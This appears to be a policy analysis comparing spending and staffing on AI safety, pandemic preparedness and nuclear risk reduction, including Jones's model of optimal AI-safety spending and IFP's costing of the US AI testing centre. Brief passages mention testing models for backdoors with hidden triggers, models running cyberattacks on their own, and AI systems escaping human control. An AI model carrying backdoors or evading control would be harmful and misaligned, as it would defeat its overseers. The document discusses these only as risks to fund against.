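The first programme exists because the hardest part of making a bomb is obtaining highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Many civilian research reactors once ran on highly enriched uranium. By the end of fiscal 2025, NNSA had converted 111 reactors and medical isotope plants to safer materials or confirmed that they had shut down. In 2027 it plans to remove 15 kg of weapons-usable material from partner countries, or confirm its disposal, and to send mobile equipment to Norway to dilute Norway's remaining stock.

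Global material security covers a wider range of dangers. Nearly half of its 2026 money went to work on radioactive sources, such as the caesium in hospital machines that irradiate blood. A terrorist could use caesium in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. Such an attack would be frightening and expensive, but it could not kill on the scale of a nuclear explosion. Someone interested only in the catastrophes named in the 2023 statement could reasonably leave this work out.

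Much of the research budget pays for monitoring. NNSA is seeking $318 million for work on detecting nuclear explosions, including the sensors it supplies for satellites, and $296 million for detecting secret weapons programmes. The sensors also serve military missions. Staff in the smaller arms control programme carry out about 10,000 technical reviews of export licence applications a year, and NNSA is refurbishing a site in Texas where researchers can test ways of verifying warheads under future treaties.

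The emergency teams are ready to respond to a stolen weapon, a home-made device or a reactor accident, and they also help protect large events such as the 2026 World Cup. Part of their requested budget would pay for experts to evaluate advanced AI models for knowledge of nuclear and radiological weapons. That work would also count as AI safety, but the request does not give its cost.

The total would rise by 1% in 2027, but money would move from prevention to response. The non-proliferation programmes would lose $194 million, or 10%, while counterterrorism and incident response would gain $154 million, or 29%. The material security programme still has extra money from 2026, which would soften some of the cut. Another part of the cut is a transfer to the weapons budget, because equipment at Los Alamos that processes surplus plutonium would move to the programme that makes new warhead cores.

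Congress may provide less than the $2.39 billion requested. The House Appropriations Committee approved $2.08 billion, a 13% cut meant partly to make other countries less dependent on American help. The armed services committees of both chambers would authorise the full request. As of mid-July, the Senate's appropriators had not produced a bill. NNSA projects that the account will grow by about 2% a year to $2.59 billion in 2031, which would do little more than keep up with inflation.

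### The Pentagon, the State Department and international bodies

The Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction programme began in 1991, when Congress agreed to help the Soviet Union secure and dismantle its weapons. It now costs roughly $300 million a year, but about $200 million of that is for biological threats and is already counted in the pandemic total. That leaves about $100 million for nuclear and other work.

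The figures available for the smaller bodies are rough, date from about 2024, and come from 80,000 Hours' career guide *Nuclear weapons*. It lists about $1 billion for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which runs the Pentagon programme and also works on chemical and biological weapons. It lists about $8 million for the State Department's arms control bureau, but that figure probably leaves out many salaries. In 2025 the department merged the bureau with its non-proliferation staff, so a current figure would cover different offices.

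The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Its budget for safety, security and verification is about €200 million, or $220 million. 80,000 Hours notes that much of this pays for the safety of nuclear power, which is outside the definition used here. Inspections probably take the largest share, so the narrow total includes $160 million of this budget.

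The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has about $125 million a year. It runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for explosions underground, underwater and in the air. The treaty has never entered into force, but the network operates. The UN's disarmament office has about $10 million, which it divides among nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons.

Governments fund all three international bodies. The totals below exclude the accounts through which the United States contributes, to avoid double counting.

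### The workforce

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) says its contractors employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight laboratories, plants and test sites. Its 2027 budget request would also fund 1,992 full-time-equivalent federal staff to oversee them. The great majority work on weapons. The agency's overview has no separate staffing figure for non-proliferation, but NNSA's 2026 budget comes to about $410,000 per worker, including equipment and buildings. At that rate, the non-proliferation account supports about 5,800 people.

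This estimate could be too low or too high. Weapons money pays for more construction, which would make the true number higher, but some non-proliferation money buys equipment for foreign governments or goes to outside companies, which would make it lower.

At an assumed $250,000 a post, the inspection and test-ban budgets would support another 1,100 people. Private money might pay for 200 more at $150,000 each. 80,000 Hours counts about 70 staff across three of the largest non-governmental organisations (the Arms Control Association, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and Ploughshares Fund). Together, these groups make up the figure of roughly 7,000.

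80,000 Hours gives a much higher guess of 20,000 people, which it got by dividing $1 billion by a salary of $50,000, a method it calls crude. Nuclear specialists earn more than $50,000, and they need laboratories, travel and security clearances. At NNSA's average cost per worker, $1 billion would pay for only about 2,400 people.

About 40% of NNSA's employees were eligible to retire when the guide appeared, and many specialists worried that too few young people were entering the field.

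### Philanthropy and the MacArthur exit

Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private giving on nuclear issues at about $47 million a year between 2014 and 2020. Yearly totals vary widely. A forecasting question, *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, lists $45.9 million for 2016, a peak of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021. The 2018 figure may include the full value of some multi-year grants, which would explain part of the peak.

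The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, gave about $15 million a year of this money. In 2015 it set a goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating existing stocks. A 2020 evaluation found that its grantees had helped reduce nuclear danger. But the evaluation did not identify how the grants could lead to a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 or a treaty on weapons-usable material by 2030, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after giving a final $30 million.

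Giving had already fallen by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, so MacArthur's departure cannot explain the whole decline, though it did make recovery harder. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) reported that nearly half of the ten core organisations the foundation supported had found at least some replacement money, but most still worried about keeping up their usual work. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor funding and working conditions.

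Toma had expected a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy planned to give around $10 million. That would have left the field with $42 million. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, put the total after MacArthur's withdrawal at about $30 million.

There is no complete figure for 2026, but the grants announced so far are small. In January, Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest remaining private funder in the field, announced $8.2 million in grants to 20 organisations (Carnegie, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). On the same day, a consortium it had organised announced $5.44 million for 12 projects (Carnegie, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). The two sums may overlap, because Carnegie helped fund eight of the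 12 projects.

The consortium received nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the promising ones at more than $68 million, so the available money covered about 8% of that total. The winners included a study of how to verify that no country has put nuclear weapons in space ($600,000) and an estimate of China's nuclear programme from public sources ($473,500). In a Ploughshares survey of the field, two-thirds of respondents named declining funding as the main challenge.

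Grant databases may also miss some private money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, received 47% of its 2025 revenue from individuals, according to its *Meeting the Moment* (2026). It spent $23.2 million that year, but only $6.8 million went to its two main nuclear programmes. Much of the rest went to biosecurity, public education and administration.

### Does it matter if 1% of the money disappears?

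Philanthropy provides about 1% of the narrow total for nuclear risk reduction, so its fall from $47 million to $30 million a year lowered that total by only about 0.6%. Congress often changes NNSA's non-proliferation account by more than that in a single year. Some people in effective altruism conclude that the loss of a large foundation is weak evidence of whether the field needs more money.

Supporters of private funding reply that it pays for work governments cannot or will not fund. Toma argues that governments pursue their own national security, which can conflict with everyone else's interests, so someone independent has to check them. Few governments will pay critics to campaign against their own weapons programmes. In 2025, for example, NTI, which does not accept money from the US government, helped organise a coalition in Nevada against a return to explosive nuclear testing, and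 the state legislature unanimously passed a resolution supporting the existing moratorium.

Unofficial diplomacy is another example. Retired officials and academics from rival countries can discuss ideas when their governments are not talking, and without committing anyone. Founders Pledge estimates that such programmes involving the United States receive $1 million to $4 million a year from philanthropy. Losing one donor who gives $1 million would cut that by at least a quarter, though it would barely change the field's total. In October 2025, NTI and its partners held a workshop in Beijing on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a government checks its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launch. The US government carried out one between 2022 and 2024, after NTI pressed for it.

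The reply shows that private money pays for different work, but not how effective that work is. Toma's examples of success include the New START treaty, which limited American and Russian warheads, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. New START expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the Iran deal has collapsed. Both may still have reduced the danger while they lasted. The field's total budget doesn't show whether another $10 million would do much good, so funders would need to judge individual projects.

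### Does deterrence count as risk reduction?

The largest disagreement is over whether spending on the arsenal itself counts as reducing nuclear risk. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fiscal Year 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book* (2026) puts the request for US nuclear weapons at $98 billion. This consists of $71 billion for the Pentagon's missiles, submarines and bombers and $27.4 billion for the Energy Department's warheads. The full request is about 35 times the narrow total for risk reduction.

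Supporters of deterrence argue that this spending prevents nuclear war. A government that expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. American protection also gives allies less reason to build their own weapons, so the arsenal may limit proliferation. NNSA takes this view, describing its weapons, naval and non-proliferation budgets as working "in concert to deter strategic attacks", though it adds that the stockpile cannot protect the country from every threat. If supporters of deterrence are right, a total that excludes the arsenal leaves out the most important part of risk reduction.

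Opponents see the weapons as part of the danger. Deterrence depends on leaders who think clearly, receive accurate information and believe they have more to lose by attacking than by waiting, and any of these conditions can fail. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. In 1961 two American nuclear bombs fell from an aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. New weapons can also prompt rivals to build more, so a mistake could release a larger number.

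Eighty years without a nuclear attack do not easily show whether deterrence works, because a small yearly risk and good luck could also explain them. 80,000 Hours found estimates of the annual chance of some kind of nuclear war ranging from about 0.25% to 2.5%. The chance of getting through 80 years without one would be 82% at the lowest estimate and still 13% at the highest.

Someone who believes in deterrence need not count the whole $98 billion as spending on reducing nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours argues that once a country can retaliate after any attack, additional weapons seem to deter little more. The arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis told the charity that rivalry between the Army, Navy and Air Force shapes US military spending far more than strategy does. The existing arsenal could therefore reduce risk while much of the planned increase does not. Defenders of the increase reply that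 the United States must now deter two large nuclear rivals at once because China's arsenal is growing.

For similar reasons, an opponent of the arsenal should accept that some of the weapons budget reduces risk. As long as warheads exist, they should be guarded. In 2026, NNSA has $1,245 million for the physical security of its sites and $82 million for dismantling retired weapons and disposing of their parts.

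The two sides do not seem to be moving closer. MacArthur's final evaluation found that some people were open to alternatives to deterrence but that beliefs about it were "more polarized than ever before".

### The narrow, middle and broad totals

The narrow total below follows the definition of nuclear risk reduction used for comparisons with AI safety. The middle total adds the rest of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's budget, except the $200 million of biological work already counted under pandemics. It also includes all the IAEA's spending on safety, security and verification, and the parts of the weapons budget that protect or dismantle warheads.

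| Source of spending | Narrow, $ million a year | Middle, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA non-proliferation and emergency response | 2,367 | 2,367 |
| Pentagon threat reduction | 100 | 800 |
| State Department arms control bureau | 8 | 8 |
| IAEA | 160 | 220 |
| Test-ban treaty organisation | 125 | 125 |
| UN disarmament office | 0 | 10 |
| NNSA site security and warhead dismantlement | 0 | 1,327 |
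| Philanthropy | 30 | 30 |
| **Total** | **2,790** | **4,887** |

The narrow total is better for comparisons because it excludes guards at a warhead plant and research on chemical weapons, which fit the definition poorly. It is probably too low, because it omits the domestic programmes of every country except the United States, as well as the intelligence agencies that watch for secret weapons programmes.

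80,000 Hours guesses that governments worldwide spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk. The budgets it lists for non-proliferation, threat reduction and international bodies total less than $4 billion, and the rest is an allowance for spending that nobody has itemised. The charity then lowers the $10 billion to $1 billion to adjust for quality, because most of the money is for preventing terrorism and proliferation rather than war between nuclear-armed countries. That adjustment may help someone choosing a career, but it would distort a comparison of budgets unless AI safety and pandemic spending were adjusted the same way.

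The broad total, which adds the US arsenal, is about $90 billion for 2026, including the $87 billion that the president requested for nuclear weapons. For 2027 it would be slightly more than $100 billion. Both figures exclude the arsenals of the other eight nuclear-armed countries. They also exclude missile defence, for which the administration's 2027 request was $85.8 billion. Supporters of missile defence could call it risk reduction too, although a country with very good defences might be more willing to strike first.

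## How large is the gap, and is equal spending the right target?

Governments spend roughly 25 times as much on nuclear risk reduction as on AI safety, and roughly 50 times as much on pandemic preparedness. Private donors, however, give AI safety eight or nine times as much as pandemic preparedness and about 30 to 40 times as much as nuclear risk reduction. When government and private spending are combined, AI safety still has the smallest budget, but by a much narrower margin. Equal spending is a useful test for neglect, but a poor budget target because it ignores what the money would achieve.

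### The three fields side by side

| | AI safety | Pandemic preparedness | Nuclear risk reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money, $ million a year | 98–209 | 4,881–11,596 | 2,760–4,857 |
| Philanthropy, $ million a year | 850–1,850 | 110–200 | 30–47 |
| Both, $ million a year | 948–2,059 | 4,991–11,796 | 2,790–4,904 |
| Staff, FTE | 1,100–3,000 | 6,000–19,000 | 7,000–12,000 |

The public spending figures for pandemics and nuclear risk are the narrow and middle totals minus philanthropy. The low figure for pandemic philanthropy leaves out the OpenAI Foundation, and the high figure assumes that Coefficient Giving spends $100 million a year on biosecurity instead of $50 million.

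The high staff figures are generous. The pandemic figure includes every employee CDC had before its 2025 cuts. The nuclear risk figure includes the people that the extra money in the middle total would employ at NNSA's average cost per person. For AI safety, "a few thousand" is counted as 3,000.

The next table divides each comparison field's figure by the one for AI safety. The like-for-like columns divide low by low and high by high. The other columns give the smallest and largest possible ratios by dividing low by high and high by low. For public nuclear money, these ratios are 13 ($2,760 million divided by $209 million) and 50 ($4,857 million divided by $98 million).

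| Measure | Pandemics, like for like | Pandemics, extremes | Nuclear, like for like | Nuclear, extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | 50–55 | 23–118 | 23–28 | 13–50 |
| Philanthropy | 0.11–0.13 | 0.06–0.24 | 0.03–0.04 | 0.02–0.06 |
| Both | 5.3–5.7 | 2.4–12 | 2.4–2.9 | 1.4–5.2 |
| Staff | 5.5–6.3 | 2–17 | 4.0–6.4 | 2.3–11 |

Governments would need to spend about $2.6 billion more a year on AI safety to match the narrow nuclear total, or about $11.4 billion more to match the middle total for pandemics. If philanthropy counts too, the gap with nuclear risk falls to between $0.7 billion and $1.8 billion.

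None of the totals includes AI companies' own spending, which could close that smaller gap. If the leading companies together spend $1.8 billion a year on work that fits the definition of AI safety, the field already has as much money as nuclear risk reduction.

### Does the gap lie in public money?

The gap is widest in the American budget. The National Nuclear Security Administration's non-proliferation account received $2,367 million in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is 237 times the $10 million appropriation for CAISI, the AI testing centre, but this compares a whole field with one small office.

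| Nuclear spending | AI spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Whole non-proliferation account, $2,367 million | CAISSI's appropriation, $10 million | 237 |
| Whole account, $2,367 million | CAISSI with its loan, $15 million | 158 |
| Whole account, 2027 request, $2,390 million | CAISSI, 2027 request, $27 million | 89 |
| Whole account, $2,367 million | All of NIST's AI work, $55 million | 43 |
| Non-proliferation and arms control programme only, $212 million | CAISSI's appropriation, $10 million | 21 |
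| Non-proliferation and arms control programme only, $212 million | All of NIST's AI work, $55 million | 4 |

The $15 million comes from the think tank IFP, which counts half of a $10 million federal loan. The $55 million is the appropriation cited in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), slightly less than the $56 million in NIST's own budget. The last row deliberately narrows the gap by keeping only the nuclear programme whose work most resembles testing and standards, and by counting all of NIST's AI research as safety. The ratio falls from 237 to 4, so the gap is in the same direction under every scope, but its size depends heavily on which scope is used.

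Missing data could not plausibly explain the worldwide gap either. The public total for AI safety leaves out China, defence agencies and the National Science Foundation (NSF). To reach the narrow nuclear total, they would together have to spend more than $2.5 billion a year on AI safety, over a third of the NSF's entire research account. The comparison totals are also incomplete, and the pandemic total must miss some American money. It includes only $540 million for the Pandemic Fund and CEPI, which other governments also finance, while Congress alone set aside $615.6 million for global health security in its 2026 foreign aid law, according to Health Policy Watch's *$9.42 Billion for Global Health as US Foreign Aid Bill Passes*.

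Philanthropists give more to AI safety than to nuclear risk reduction under every definition tried. Carnegie Corporation reports that an index of all peace and security grants captured roughly $240 million in 2018. That category is much wider than nuclear risk, yet even the cautious AI safety figure for 2026 is three and a half times as large. Without Coefficient, AI safety would still receive about seven times as much as nuclear risk reduction.

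This reversal is recent. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* reports that donors gave $72.9 million to nuclear issues in 2017. That was about eight times what the whole AI safety field spent that year. The gap is therefore in public money, and private donors have filled part of it within a decade.

Other governments' AI budgets are a more modest benchmark. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI testing centre, CAISI, if it gave the same share of its budget as Britain. That looks high, because UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005% of British public spending of roughly £1.3 trillion, and the same share of the $7 trillion US budget would be about $350 million. Both figures are far above CAISI's present budget but far below the cost of matching spending on nuclear risk reduction.

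### Jones's model

A target of equal spending is based on existing budgets. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the value of the lives at stake. The model treats the population as one typical person who divides income between ordinary consumption and reducing the risk. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI whatever this person does. The danger comes once, after ten years in the main version, and either kills everyone or passes. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations.

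At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar of consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a short formula:

share of income spent on safety ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum. The risk is 1%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, so the value of life is 180. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 shows that the person would spend about 1.8% of GDP on safety.

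Effectiveness is the hardest of these to know, so the full model uses a curve instead of a single number. Half of the 1% risk remains however much is spent. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the rest, and spending another year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that is left. The risk falls from 1% to 0.75%, then to 0.625%, and never goes below 0.5%.

In this version, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years left to live when the danger arrives. Those years are worth $7.5 million, or roughly 120 years of consumption after discounting, so avoiding a 1% chance of losing them is worth 1.2 years of consumption. Money can remove at most half the risk, so the person would pay at most 0.6 years' worth. Jones then subtracts 0.2 for imperfect effectiveness, which leaves 0.4 years' worth, or 40% of GDP. This shortcut works only for small budgets, and the exact solution is 15.8% of GDP a year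 for ten years. For the United States, that would be about $4.9 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of all federal spending.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones cites the pandemic as a precedent for such large sums. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In an earlier model that assumed a death rate of 0.44%, Jones and two colleagues estimated that people would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

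The comparison has limits, some of which Jones acknowledges. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. The loss was also a response to a danger people could already see, so although it is good evidence that people accept huge costs during a catastrophe, it is weak evidence that they will pay to prevent one. Even using the middle total, the United States spends only about 0.03% of GDP a year on pandemic preparedness.

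### How the answer changes

The table below gives Jones's results when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk that remains, % |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39 |
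| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |

A higher probability of catastrophe always raises the best budget, but more effective spending can raise or lower it. Spending is a waste if it barely reduces the risk, and a smaller sum is enough if it reduces the risk a great deal. The best budget is therefore lower when spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk than when it removes half. Valuing one future generation as large as today's population nearly doubles the main result, to 29.5%.

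The best budget can also be zero. In Jones's test, safety spending is worthwhile only if the product of three numbers exceeds one: the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years, and the most the person would pay. In the main version, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. Halving the starting risk still leaves a best budget of 8.3%, and cutting the share eliminated from 50% to 20% leaves 7.2%. But the two changes together give 0.2 × 10 × 0.3, or 0.6, so the person should spend nothing.

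To deal with this uncertainty, Jones ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When the starting risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of simulations with a best budget of zero fell to 13%.

### A problem with the arithmetic

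These budgets look too large for the model's own values. In the main version, removing all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP, yet the person spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or almost 1.6 years of GDP, to remove two-thirds of that risk. The model uses all ten years of spending to calculate how far the risk falls but weighs the benefit against only one year of lost consumption, which appears to be the cause.

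If all ten years count as a cost, the first dollar in the main version buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero. Large-scale spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk passes about 2.4%. At 5%, the corrected version recommends roughly 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Those estimates can still support a very large budget, but supporting one at a 1% risk requires more optimistic assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. The simulations have the same problem, which weakens the claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios.

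*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similarly large figure by a different method, but it assumes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 30% a year. Much of the 10% of consumption that its planner would give up therefore goes toward guaranteeing that growth as well as survival.

Neither model helps much in deciding whether spending on AI safety should match spending on nuclear risk reduction. Jones's curve describes what spending a full year of US GDP, about $31 trillion, would achieve. Public and philanthropic funding for AI safety totals less than one fifteen-thousandth of that, and the first few billion dollars of research could be far more productive than the curve implies.

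A break-even calculation is more useful at this scale. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Matching public spending on nuclear risk reduction would take an extra $2.6 billion a year, which would pay for itself if each year's spending cut the chance of everyone dying by one in 1.3 million. Matching pandemic preparedness would take an extra $11.4 billion a year, which would have to cut that chance by about one in 300,000. The curve in Jones's main version implies that $2.6 billion would cut it by only one in 3.4 million, too little to break even. But the curve rests on a guess about how effective research is, and the $2.6 billion would break even if research were three times as productive.

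### Probabilities that nobody has measured

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this way of setting policy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a well-founded probability needs either a record of similar events, such as the car accidents that insurers use to set prices, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, so forecasts of it are personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. The effects of a policy are just as uncertain, and people may disagree about whether it would raise or lower the risk.

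Jones replied in an interview with Stanford GSB that "the fact that it's there and not zero" is enough to justify action because life is so valuable. The model does not support that, because its best budget is zero at a starting risk of 0.1% with everything else unchanged. A better reply is that a government spending $10 million a year on testing AI models has made a judgement about the danger, even if it refuses to estimate the risk.

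Narayanan and Kapoor's objection rules out using anyone's probability estimate to choose between $3 billion and $30 billion. It does less damage to the break-even calculation, which depends only on whether a programme could plausibly reduce risk by a small amount. It also supports parity, because parity requires no probability estimate.

### Should other budgets be the benchmark?

Equal spending would also repeat any mistakes in the comparison budgets. Nuclear budgets still reflect the materials and institutions of the Cold War. If Congress accepted the president's proposed cuts to pandemic preparedness for 2027, AI safety would move closer to parity even if its own funding did not change.

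The agencies responsible for American medical defences think their budgets are far too small. ASPR puts their needs for 2025 to 2029 at $66.9 billion and expects funding at the proposed 2026 level to cover only half. Most of the need falls in 2027 to 2029, for which CIDRAP reports a need of $53.5 billion and flat funding of $20 billion, or 37%. On these figures, an AI safety budget that matched pandemic preparedness would match a budget that covers just over a third of the estimated need.

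Supporters of parity could answer that because pandemic preparedness needs more money, equal spending is a minimum. But agencies have an interest in reporting large needs, and ASPR's estimate covers more than outbreaks and by design does not account for competing priorities. Pandemic preparedness's need for more money also does not show that AI safety needs the same amount, because the money buys different things in each field.

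### What would the next dollar achieve?

A government trying to save as many lives as possible would compare what an extra dollar achieves in each field and move money towards the field where it achieves more. Two equally dangerous risks could then deserve very different budgets. Much of the pandemic and nuclear money pays for equipment, the removal of uranium, and stockpiles such as smallpox vaccine. AI safety researchers need salaries and computing power, but they have no comparable stockpiles to maintain.

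The staff figures suggest that equal budgets would not mean equal effort. AI safety has roughly $690,000 to $860,000 in public and philanthropic money per worker, compared with about $400,000 in nuclear risk reduction. Some of the AI money is for later years, so the difference may be smaller. Even so, a field with more money per worker could struggle to spend several times as much quickly.

Detailed costings also produce smaller sums than equal spending would. IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Matching NNSA's non-proliferation account would give it 28 times that. IFP costed only one centre's tasks, so the whole field could reasonably need much more, but the estimate shows how far equal spending can be from a budget based on actual work.

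The best argument for parity is that nobody can measure these returns reliably. Small fields often have cheap, valuable projects that nobody has funded, and a large gap with comparable fields is a reason to look for them. This supports using the ratios to decide where to investigate, but not giving AI safety $2.6 billion before anyone has found enough good projects.

### Making developers pay

Governments may not need to finance AI safety from general taxation, since the companies that create the risk are rich enough to pay. Jones argues that competition stops them from doing enough voluntarily, because each company sees little point in slowing down if its rivals would carry on anyway. Jones suggests taxing graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, and spending the revenue on safety research.

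A 1% tax on the chips would raise $2.6 billion a year if companies spent $260 billion a year on them and the tax did not reduce sales. That would be enough to close the gap in public spending between AI risk reduction and nuclear risk reduction. Customers would pay some of the cost through higher prices.

A tax changes who pays for safety work but doesn't determine how much should be done. If the government collects and spends the money, it is still public spending and would count towards parity. If the law instead requires companies to do the work themselves, the public budget needs to cover little more than checking the results.

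### Spending on resilience instead

Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the effort should go into resilience, meaning society's ability to limit and recover from harm whatever its cause. They think AI is a powerful but normal technology, like electricity or the internet, and that people will adopt it gradually and can keep it under control. On this view, the main danger comes from how people use AI. A terrorist who gets advice from an AI model still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skills, and governments can intervene at each of those steps.

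*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that security experts use AI to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do, and that companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders better. The essay also rejects nuclear non-proliferation as a model for AI. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and restrictions on advanced models might delay their spread by only a few months.

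Narayanan and Kapoor urge governments to "invest heavily" in resilience, and say governments have failed to do so partly because so many agencies and legislators would have to cooperate. They also want more research on AI risks, but with different priorities, such as finding out how criminals and terrorists actually use AI. That research and some of the early warning systems they recommend would count as AI safety.

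Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience is strongest for misuse. Better defences against a pandemic help whether the virus came from nature, a laboratory accident or an AI-assisted attack, so the money isn't wasted if fears about AI prove wrong. Resilience is less reassuring if AI systems escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some measures they favour, such as promoting open-source models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain, but they consider that danger much less likely than their critics do.

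*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, calls their view of AI "deeply wrong" and objects to inferring from gradual adoption that AI resembles past technologies. Its author still thinks their policy conclusions may be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology cannot safely slow down its own defences.

Following Narayanan and Kapoor's advice could make the funding gap look larger. A programme to screen DNA orders would count as pandemic preparedness, even if legislators created it because of AI. Each dollar spent on it would widen the measured gap between AI safety and pandemic spending, while making an AI-assisted attack less likely to succeed.

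## What would equal budgets pay for?

Matching the US nuclear non-proliferation budget of $2.39 billion a year would pay for about 5,300 people in AI safety. Matching the middle total for pandemic preparedness, $11.7 billion, would pay for about 26,000. Both staffing figures assume that each person costs as much as an employee of a well-funded government testing centre. They fall by about two-thirds if each person also needs $1 million a year in computing power. Fees on AI developers could cover testing and audits, but taxpayers or donors would probably have to pay for most of the research.

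### A costed plan for the US centre

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the American testing centre, now called CAISI, a long list of tasks. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, priced the work task by task. It estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million a year and one able to do everything on the list would cost $84 million. IFP based the estimates on conversations with organisations that test models and on staffing at similar bodies, such as UK AISI.

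The plan has four workstreams. The number of posts below comes from dividing each sum by $350,000, IFP's cost for one technical employee.

| Workstream | Cost, $ million | Posts | Examples of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 | Hiring researchers, running hackathons, working with the military research agency DARPA |
| Develop tests and standards | 24.6 | 70 | Tests for help with weapons and for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) |
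| Monitor AI and run the tests | 13.7 | 39 | Testing American and foreign models, tracking how other countries use AI |
| Share findings and coordinate | 10.2 | 29 | Briefing agencies, negotiating international standards, working with companies |
| **Total** | **52.0** | **149** | |

Almost half the money goes to building tests. IFP expects this work to be heaviest at the start, because a finished test can be used for years without a major update and its builders can then move to running it. Running a test well also takes time, because staff have to try different supporting software to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check that it didn't fail because of a badly written question.

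The limited version would test new models for the most serious risks and write basic standards. It would have no staff for hackathons or joint work with DARPA, and little time for companies or foreign partners. The president's 2027 request of $27 million would pay for roughly this version. IFP points out that the administration prepared the request before Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed how much better models had become at carrying out cyberattacks on their own.

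The full plan also needs managers, support staff, overhead, contractors and computing, which bring the total to about $84 million. IFP allows one support employee for every six to ten technical ones, but at those ratios the published parts add up to between $74 million and $79 million. In one place IFP says the centre needs "at least" $84 million, and in another it describes that figure as an upper limit.

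Earlier proposals were smaller. In March 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024) welcomed President Biden's request for $50 million for the US AI Safety Institute. In January 2025, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) urged Congress to give NIST the extra $47.7 million it had sought for AI. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2026 for the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

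If the United States matched Britain's share of public spending, IFP's figure of $850 million a year would pay for about 1,900 people. The more likely figure of about $350 million would still pay for 770, four times as many as the full plan.

### The cost of one post

IFP starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and other running costs, which gives about $350,000. The remaining additions are:

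- 10% for other overhead, which brings the cost to $385,000
- 10% of that sum for contracts and grants, or $38,500
- 8% of the same sum for computing, or $30,800

Each post therefore costs about $454,000, and $84 million pays for about 185 of them.

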